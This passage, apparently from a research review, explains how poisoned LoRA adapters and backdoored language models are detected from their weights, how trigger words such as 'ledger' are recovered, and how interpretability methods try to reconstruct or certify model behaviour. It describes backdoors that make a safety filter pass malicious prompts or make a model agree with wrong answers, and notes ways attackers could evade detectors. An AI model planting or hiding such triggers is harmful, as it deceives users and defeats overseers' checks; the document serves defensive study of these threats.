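In the example above, the singular values were 5 and 0.5. The larger value's share of the total is 5/5.5, or 0.91, and the entropy is 0.30. If both values were equal, the share would be 0.5 and the entropy 0.69. The researchers expected backdoors to produce concentrated differences like the one in the example, because the rule "if the trigger appears, give this reply" is simple.

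Each of three models, with about 2 to 3 billion weights, had its own classifier, trained on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. Each classifier correctly identified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for its model.

The classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean adapters, but that is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 6%. Even a 1% rate would produce 2,000 false alarms on a site with 200,000 clean adapters. The test adapters contained the same two types of trigger as the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues add that they didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade detection.

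### What happens with larger models

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried to detect poisoned adapters with a single number. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the backdoor in the poisoned ones made the filter let such prompts through. For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change to each of the 196 modified matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of these sizes.

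On a model with 1.5 billion weights, all 30 poisoned adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones, which is an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the gap was small. The highest clean value was 0.0001052 and the lowest poisoned value was 0.0001062.

The AUROC fell to 0.65 on a model of the same family with 7 billion weights. There were 19 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, so the statistic correctly ranked about 49 of the 76 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. None of the similar statistics Lelle tried did better than 0.70. At this size, an adapter's random starting weights affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. A test that ran the model with various phrases still worked.

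Both AUROC figures are uncertain because there were only four clean adapters at each size. The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, which may partly explain why the trace was weaker. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

The results also varied with the model and with the adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in its first thin matrix. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, although several related statistics separated the six available adapters perfectly. A cut-off chosen for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files, but would still need a set of known adapters at each rank to choose the cut-off.

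Lelle disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about which features are informative. Lelle found that size was the best indicator and that most measures of concentration were close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest of their five features and that concentration was much better. Their adapters changed only the attention matrices, while Lelle's also changed the multi-layer perceptrons, where most of the signal was. Each classifier may have learned what backdoors look like under one training recipe, rather than a general sign of a backdoor.

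IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran the largest research programme on this problem. The programme, called TrojAI, was a long series of detection challenges covering image recognition, language and game playing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), as quoted by Khilar, similarly found that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and gets much worse on large and complex ones.

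### Naming a trigger from the weights

A classifier can flag an adapter as poisoned, but it doesn't show the owner which trigger phrase to avoid. Khilar, an independent researcher, tried to recover part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model.

The models in this preprint answer questions about capital cities and learned to ignore the wrong answers that users often suggest. The poisoned models also learned to agree with the user whenever the prompt began with a certain phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", with correct answers, so a method that only detected that some opening phrase was special could easily pick the wrong one. Khilar also kept the input table fixed during fine-tuning, so the trigger couldn't be found in the rows where Land and Bartolo had looked for neglected tokens.

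The method has four steps.

**1. Measuring the activations for each token.** Khilar runs the trusted parent model on every token k in the vocabulary, placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and averages the activations that enter layer l at that token to get x_l(k). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one processor, and the results can be reused for every suspect model with the same parent.

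**2. Measure how strongly the weight difference acts on each token.** Here the difference is between the suspect and a clean fine-tuned version of the same parent. The score is the length of the resulting change,

s_l(k) = ‖ΔW·x_l(k)‖,

averaged over a few matrices that read the token's activations. In the earlier example, a token with activations (0.6, 0.8) would score 5, and one with activations (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.5.

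**3. Compare each score with what is normal for that token.** The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning any version of the same parent tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the scores for every pair among five clean fine-tuned models, and uses their mean and standard deviation for each token:

z_l(k) = (s_l(k) − mean for token k) / (standard deviation for token k).

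Suppose "the" scores 5 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 2. If "the" averages 4.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 10, so "ledger" is much more suspicious even though its raw score is lower.

**4. Pick the most unusual token.** The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the token with the highest value.

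For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing this word and confirm the backdoor by running the model in a safe setting.

Khilar fixed the procedure before making the trigger phrases for the main test. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 poisoned models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium, both of which have fewer than 0.5 billion weights. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, but the result can't be luck, since a token chosen at random from the vocabulary would almost never be part of the trigger. The standardisation in step 3 was essential. In a comparison on three models, the method found the trigger in all three with standardisation and in none without it.

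The highest z can also be used to detect backdoors without anyone looking at the word. It flagged all the ordinary backdoors, but also two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained with a smaller step size than usual. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight difference removed these false alarms. Such differences in training are likely to matter in real audits, because an auditor rarely knows how someone trained a suspect model.

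All the experiments used one artificial task and one type of bad behaviour. Khilar didn't run the complete method on a larger model. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the raw scores ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th, but raw scores had also failed on GPT-2-medium, where standardised scores succeeded. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. An attacker who knew the statistic could also defeat the method without weakening the backdoor, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted backdoors can't be detected from the weights.

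Naming one word may be enough in practice, because a backdoor often responds to more than the exact phrase its maker chose. Even the maker might not know exactly what would set it off. The trigger in Lelle's main experiments cited a particular internet standard, one of a numbered series called RFCs. The poisoned model with 1.5 billion weights reacted to almost any RFC citation, but only occasionally to similar citations of other standards. A Llama model trained on the same phrase reacted to nearly any opening that began with "per", the first word of the trigger.

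### A trace is not a mechanism

The unusual response to "ledger" is a trace of changes that training made to the weights when it planted the backdoor. The backdoor largely works without those changes. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

This is possible because training built the behaviour into more layers than it needed. In three models, Khilar restored layers one after another, starting with the first, and the backdoor stopped working only after 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. Restoring any four neighbouring layers was not enough. Conversely, in one model whose backdoor had stopped working during later training, the method still returned a word from the trigger.

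Lelle found a similar mismatch between the weights that changed most and those that mattered most. A poisoned adapter let through 73% of 30 malicious prompts containing the trigger. Lelle then replaced the outputs of one type of matrix with those from a clean adapter, four neighbouring layers at a time.

| Type of matrix | Average increase in the size of its changes, poisoned compared with clean adapters | Lowest share of malicious prompts let through after replacement |
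|---|---|---|
| Gate (multi-layer perceptron) | 2.91% | 10% |
| Down (multi-layer perceptron) | 1.87% | 3% |
| Value (attention) | 0.40% | 47% |

Replacing the output of the down matrices disrupted the backdoor more than replacing the output of the gate matrices, even though the gate matrices had grown the most. In an earlier version of the paper, Lelle had proposed that the backdoor ran through the gate matrices. The multi-layer perceptrons did matter more than attention, which was consistent with the growth figures. The experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, so the gate matrices might matter more than the down matrices in other adapters.

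A trace can be useful even if the mechanism remains unknown. For six trigger phrases, Khilar took the word that the method had found and deleted it from every prompt before the prompt reached the model. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average. Editing the weights instead, so that they no longer responded to the word, reduced it to 10%.

But the word "ledger" doesn't reveal that the backdoor makes the model agree with wrong answers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the weights sometimes also show what a backdoor does. Their poisoned adapters made a model output a word such as "HACKED", and the researchers translated the strongest output direction of one attention matrix into a ranked list of tokens. In the most heavily poisoned adapters, the highest-ranked token related to "HACKED" was about fifth on average. In the most lightly poisoned ones, the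 top 20 usually contained no related token, although the classifier still detected the test adapters without error. A fixed reply like this is unusually easy to recognise because a single word describes the whole behaviour. To recognise in the weights that a model agrees with whatever the user suggests, which no single word describes, an auditor would have to work out what the changed layers compute.

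## Reconstructing a model's computation from its weights

Khilar's method could show that a poisoned model reacts to the word "ledger", but not how the model gets from that word to agreeing with the user. For that, a researcher needs a mechanistic explanation, which divides the network into parts, describes what each part computes and shows how the parts together produce the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

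A good test of an explanation is therefore whether it correctly predicts what the network does on untried inputs. For example, the toy network behaves like a distance calculator in every test on numbers up to 100, but only an explanation that includes unit C predicts its answers for much larger numbers.

### Reading attention as a table of tokens

A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer adds its results to these lists. An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has four weight matrices, called query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). If x is the current token's list of activations and y is an earlier token's, the head gives the earlier token the score

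(Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y.

Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then multiplies OVy by the earlier token's share and adds the result to the current token's list.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attention head's four matrices affect its output only through two products. QᵀK determines which tokens attend to which, and OV determines what the head then outputs. The products are easier to interpret than the separate matrices because some arbitrary choices cancel out. For example, doubling Q and halving K changes both matrices but not QᵀK.

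In a model with a single attention layer and no multi-layer perceptron (MLP), x and y come straight from the input table. A researcher can therefore compute the attention score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, ignoring their positions, without running the model on any text. Multiplying OVy by the output table shows how much attending to each token raises the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues use both results to find patterns of the form "A … B C", where C becomes more likely after B if A occurred earlier. The model's direct path from the input table to the output table can only learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

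In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 models of this kind to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one head and about 8,300 weights. In the attention table, the score depends almost entirely on the number the head might attend to, and rises by about 1.24 each time that number increases by 1. Softmax uses exponentials, so 50 gets e^1.24, or roughly 3.4, times as much attention as 49. In the other table, the largest entry in most rows is on the diagonal, so attending to 50 mainly raises the score of the answer 50. The models therefore find the largest number by attending most to large numbers and copying them.

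The tables also show where this might fail. For numbers below about 7, the diagonal entry is not always the largest, so a model could give a wrong answer when all four numbers are that small. Only about 0.012% of inputs are like this, so a test on 1,000 random inputs would probably miss them.

In deeper models, later heads act on the results of earlier ones, so two tables per head no longer capture the whole computation. Elhage and colleagues found that models with two attention layers develop "induction heads", which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The number of possible routes through a model also grows quickly with depth. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads each has 33^32, or about 4 × 10^48, routes, because information can pass through any one head or skip the layer at each stage. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of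 their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them.

### Translating weights into words

Another way to read weights, which also works for MLPs, is to check which tokens they would make more likely. Each hidden unit in an MLP adds a fixed list of weights to the activations whenever it is active. This list is as long as a row of the output table, so a researcher can compare it with every row to find those tokens. If the top tokens were "Paris", "London" and "Rome", the unit would probably relate to cities. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same idea to find traces of "HACKED" in poisoned adapters.

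*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) tested such translations on GPT-2. For a given input, the researchers took the most active units in a layer and checked whether those units' top tokens included the top tokens for the layer's activations as a whole. They concluded that the translated weights match the activations at least to some extent.

However, this method works only for content that a word can express, and it shows only a unit's direct effect on the output. For example, the role of a unit in an early layer may be to signal to later layers that the user has made a claim, and its top tokens might then look random.

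### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known detailed explanation of a trained transformer concerns addition on a clock. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 weights to add two numbers, a and b, on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

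The network had learned to place numbers on a circle. For a given frequency k, the number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two angles is then the same as adding on the clock, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The computation has three steps:

1. The input table converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

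   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but some wrong answers come very close. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 gets 0.998. The network therefore adds the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer off by 8 gets about 1.4.

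Nanda and colleagues checked this account against both the weights and the activations. Cosine and sine waves at the five frequencies account for the combined output weights with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their overall size. The MLP's activations also contain the cosines and sines of the sum, as the account predicts, and these explain between 93% and 98% of the variation in the relevant directions. A sum of five cosine waves explains 95% of the variation in the network's final scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

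So the unexplained part seems to be mostly noise. But a figure like 95% can't establish that on its own, because an exception for one pair of numbers out of 12,769 would hardly change it. A computer can look for exceptions by running this network on every pair, but a language model has too many possible inputs to check them all.

The explanation also may not apply to other networks that do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. Even the original mechanism has taken years to work out fully. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still investigates exactly how a trained network uses the waves, and why training finds them from a random start.

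### More features than dimensions

Nanda and colleagues knew the task exactly and could describe the solution with school trigonometry. A language model has to track a vast number of things, such as the text's language, whether a quotation is open, and who is speaking. Researchers call these things features, and a model probably has far more features than activations per token.

A network can fit in the extra features by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. For example, a network with only two activations can represent three features by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, the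 result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. This works well when features rarely occur together, as is true of most topics in ordinary text.

Superposition makes individual weights hard to interpret, because each one acts on several features at once. Sharkey and colleagues note that single units and attention heads in trained networks tend to respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as there are activations passed between layers for each token. Halfway through a model with 50 layers, the earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many hidden units as there are activations to carry their results.

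A computation may also be spread over several heads and layers, and how its parts interact depends on the input. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on one prompt can pass a signal on another, and attention patterns change with the text. An explanation based on one set of prompts may therefore miss interactions that occur only on others.

### Splitting a language model's weights into pieces

Units and heads are poor candidates for the parts of a mechanism, so some researchers look for better candidates in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two early methods. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition splits a trained network into components that add up to the original weights, and trains them so that only a few are needed for each input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition needs less compute because it uses simpler components and trains a function to estimate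 which ones matter.

A successor, called VPD, is the first of these methods to have handled a complete language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the input and output tables. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

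each of which responds to one pattern in the activations and writes another. This looks like the singular value decomposition of a weight difference, but there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The method also chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's final output.

For every token, a second network estimates how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the unimportant pieces should leave the output unchanged, and Bushnaq and colleagues require this to hold for any combination of them, whether removed wholly or partly. Without this rule, a decomposition could contain a separate piece for every training example, each reproducing one output perfectly. Together, these pieces would form a lookup table that had nothing to do with how the model works. The rule prevents this because some of the pieces would stay switched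 on when they weren't needed and make the output wrong. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so during training a search program looks for those that change the output most.

The result was about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed 205 per token on average. To measure how much of the model these pieces capture, the researchers compared the pieces' prediction loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in its training.

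| Pieces kept for each token | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 pieces per token therefore reproduce a model only about as good as the original was an eighth of the way through training, or earlier. Its loss is close to the original's, but the last small improvements in loss take most of the training and may include many of the rarer skills.

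The pieces are also less separable than they are meant to be. A program searched for damaging ways to remove pieces that were supposed to be unimportant. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, where 0 means identical probabilities. After 320 steps, it was 40.2, which means the output had become completely different.

The decomposition reveals some computations that are hard to see by looking at units and heads. For example, many models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together produce that behaviour across several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

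Another example is the text "< u , v", after which the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. Bushnaq and colleagues found 158 pieces that together preserve this prediction even when the search program tampers with the rest. They needed only 14 pieces to produce the prediction with everything else switched off, but those 14 failed completely under the tampering test. Switching everything else off can also be badly misleading about which pieces matter. When they removed one layer's attention output from the full model, the probability fell to 1.5%. When they removed the same pieces from the 158 and switched everything else off, it stayed near 100%, as if that layer contributed nothing.

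Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the output of a single piece so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an unusually easy case.

Even the list of 158 pieces doesn't fully explain the bracket prediction. It comes with a graph of how strongly each piece influenced the others on that one prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it involves training both the pieces and the second network, and searching for damaging combinations throughout. The researchers have not yet applied it to a model as large as the ones people use as chatbots.

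### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models in which most weights are exactly zero, rather than analysing an existing model. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit connects to just a few others.

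The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

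The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

A circuit for counting brackets can be used to test predictions on new inputs. The circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, while a simple list with one averages 0.1. But a nested list with two opening brackets among 100 tokens averages only 0.02, so the model should mistake it for a simple one.

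It did, and Gao and colleagues also predicted correctly that an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list would make the model close the list twice. The long lists even caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Correct predictions like these are much stronger evidence for an explanation than a good fit to the examples that produced it, because nobody would otherwise have had a particular reason to try these inputs.

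Each of the three circuits studied closely took a researcher about a day, and the explanations cover only what the parts do in one task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in the full model, nine of which are in the circuit. The six main channels of the bracket-counting circuit have 283. To isolate a circuit, the researchers fixed every deleted unit at its average value over ordinary code, so the circuit leaves out anything unusual those units might do in the full model on an unusual input.

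*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by trying to explain individual weights without reference to a particular task. It reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models. Together with the zero weights, which need no explanation, these make up a large share of all the weights.

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones. Training sparse models also doesn't directly help someone read an ordinary model they have downloaded. To study existing ordinary models, Gao and colleagues have trained sparse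 models alongside them, with extra layers that translate between the two models' activations. Changing the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model produced, but they describe these results as preliminary.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues used their explanation of how the models find the largest of four numbers to prove how accurate those models are. The obvious proof is to run a model on all 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs. A shorter proof uses the explanation where it applies and assumes that the unexplained parts of the model do as much harm as they can. It counts the model as correct on an input if the model would still give the right answer under that assumption.

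One such proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because attention, copying and the direct path contribute separately to the output. More compact proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. The figures below are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
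| Treat the three contributions separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, so the guarantees fall because the proofs are shorter. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee tends to be stronger when the explanation matches the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, since a vague or wrong explanation won't lead to a proof that is both short and strong.

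A proof also shows how much an explanation does not rule out. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, more than enough for a backdoor, even though these models have only 8,300 weights and no MLP.

The main obstacle to proofs for larger models is that small unexplained errors can compound. If each of ten layers could increase an error by up to 10%, the error could grow to 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its original size. In practice, errors in different layers partly cancel out, but this can't be assumed in a proof without a reason. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

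### Methods that start from activations

Most work on large models starts from activations rather than weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers train it on activations recorded while the model processes a large amount of text. Transcoders are similar, but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which of these directions influenced which others and how they affected the answer.

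These tools have produced most of what researchers know about the features inside large models, but they can only describe what a model does on the text used. If someone ran the toy network on numbers from 0 to 100 and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations, unit C would always be at zero, so the autoencoder would learn nothing about it. An attribution graph for the input (7, 3) would also omit unit C.

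The list of directions depends on the researchers' choices as well. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and about 32,000 directions and found that the larger transcoders used nearly all the extra directions, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones. When they varied the number of pieces in VPD from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Replacing real computations with imitations also loses information. They cite an experiment that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions. The resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of the computation.

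Gao and colleagues add that attempts to connect these directions using the weights alone have given noisy results, so researchers have to analyse each prompt separately to get a clear graph. Such a graph can explain a suspicious reply that someone has already found, but it does little to help predict which prompts would produce one.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, but it still uses ordinary text to decide which pieces matter. A backdoor that never became active in that text would probably end up among the pieces marked as unimportant, or in the small remainder that the pieces leave out. It would still be somewhere in the decomposition, because the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, whereas an autoencoder's list of directions might contain no trace of it.

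### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Researchers disagree about whether methods like these could ever certify that a model lacks some behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Doing so would require accounting for every part of the model that might produce the behaviour on some input, whereas showing that a behaviour is present only requires explaining the part that produces it.

Some researchers hope that explanations can become complete enough for this, at least for chosen subjects. Bushnaq and colleagues want to combine explanations of single prompts into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of a whole model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart of an advanced model only on situations that involve deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. They think this could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But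 they also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no method of this kind would produce a complete account.

Researchers also disagree about how strict the standard should be. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that an explanation has to hold up under every tampering test, because a thorough search can always exploit random noise in parts that have almost no effect in practice. They propose that an explanation only needs to be reliable for the changes people would actually make and the inputs they care about. Gross and colleagues similarly suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of how errors typically combine.

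These standards seem right for someone who wants to edit a model or understand its usual behaviour. They are too weak to rule out a planted behaviour, because whoever planted it could have deliberately chosen an unusual trigger and hidden the behaviour in what looks like harmless noise on typical inputs. A worst-case proof would solve this problem, but so far such proofs exist only for tiny models, and even there the shorter ones leave hundreds of thousands or even millions of inputs unaccounted for. Even after explaining 95% of a language model's computation, a researcher would know almost nothing about how the other 5% would respond to a trigger phrase.

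## Language models as readers of weights

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to work out each of their three circuits, even though they had trained the models to be easy to read. A language model can read far more numbers in a day than a person can. Several groups have therefore given language models the weights of another network and asked them questions about that network.

Suppose someone gives a language model the toy network's twelve weights, including those of the faulty unit C. There are three things it might be able to do:

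- calculate the output for (7, 3);
- say that someone trained the network to return the distance between two numbers;
- point out, without a hint, that the answers are wrong when x1 + x2 is above 1999.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Someone with a pocket calculator can do the first without knowing what the network is for. Someone can do the second by a lucky guess, because computing a distance is a common exercise. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour needs the third.

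### Calculating with the weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tested calculation on tiny transformers that read four tokens and sort them into one of ten classes. Each has a single layer and about 2,000 weights, not counting the input table. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to read these networks. They turned each row of a weight matrix into an artificial token, labelled with the matrix it came from. The reader got a different network at every training step, so it couldn't memorise the answers.

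The model first had to learn to multiply a matrix by a list of numbers. Its accuracy stayed around 10%, the same as guessing, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. It never learned to do the multiplication when the tokens had no labels.

The researchers then asked the reader to work out the output of a whole MLP in one forward pass, and its accuracy plateaued at 45%. The right answer is h + MLP(h), where h is the input activations, and a classifier that uses only h gets 45.1%. The reader had apparently found this shortcut and hardly used the weight matrices.

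Splitting the calculation into steps solved the problem. In the final version, the reader runs once for each of five matrix multiplications in the small network's forward pass, and ordinary code does everything in between. This gave the right answer 99% of the time on networks that the reader hadn't seen. The achievement is modest, since a computer can do the same calculation exactly in a fraction of a second, but it shows that a language model can learn to use weights as input and that the hard part was chaining the steps together.

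General-purpose language models can turn the weights of some networks back into a working program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested this on a network that plays the computer game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training. The researchers asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to turn the weights back into a Python program. Both models could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the network. Each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

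However, only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and they make its units act as on/off switches. The network is more like a compiled program than an ordinarily trained network, in which nearly all weights are non-zero. The result is weak evidence about whether a language model could do the same with a trained network.

### Naming a network's task

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Astra read the weights of several neural networks. Weight-space programming means reading, repairing and writing a network's weights by reasoning about them rather than by training. In one experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a trained game-playing network and no tools, and answered with 99% confidence that the game was Breakout. It also named the shapes that small image generators draw and the language that a tiny transformer had learned.

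The experiments vary in strength. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the researchers for releasing complete logs, but notes that some results come from thousands of trials and others from three or four correct answers on toy problems. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) recommends separating reading without tools from analysis with code, because the original post combines them.

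Goworek and colleagues repeated the game experiment with four games and three runs per game, and Astra and Opus 5.5 were each right all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than guessing, so their answers depended on the weights.

This control matters more for weaker models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but it was also right in 4 of 14 cases with shuffled weights, so its score may not show even a partial ability. For shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight. Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop, did get some information from the weights. It named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 after shuffling.

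The task is also easier than it sounds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that each input to these networks is one square of a 10 × 10 grid, and that the prompt says what kind of object each input shows, such as the player or a moving object. With five kinds of object and 32 units in the first layer, the first matrix has 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 weights, or 93% of the 17,253, and each belongs to a known square and kind of object. Goedecke used three lines of code to plot the average strength of these weights as a heatmap, which shows the maze from Pac-Man.

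Goworek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training networks on three games they invented. Astra recovered where things are on the board, which a heatmap also shows. It mostly missed how the games work, such as what each action does, and often named a familiar game whose rules didn't fit.

### Changing the order of the labels

A language model might get a correct name from the weights or from knowing which networks people usually train. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried to separate these two sources by testing Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Opus 5.5 received every weight as text, rounded to three decimals. It had no tools, and the prompt didn't name the dataset or the classes.

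One classifier had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but its outputs were numbered and had no names. In the dataset's usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus 5.5 identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence. It cited the signs of the weights in the last layer, which do separate these two groups.

Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changed only the numbering, so the classifier was as accurate as before.

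| Output | Class in the usual order | Real class after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bird | Airplane |
| 4 | Deer | Automobile |
| 5 | Dog | Ship |
| 7 | Horse | Truck |

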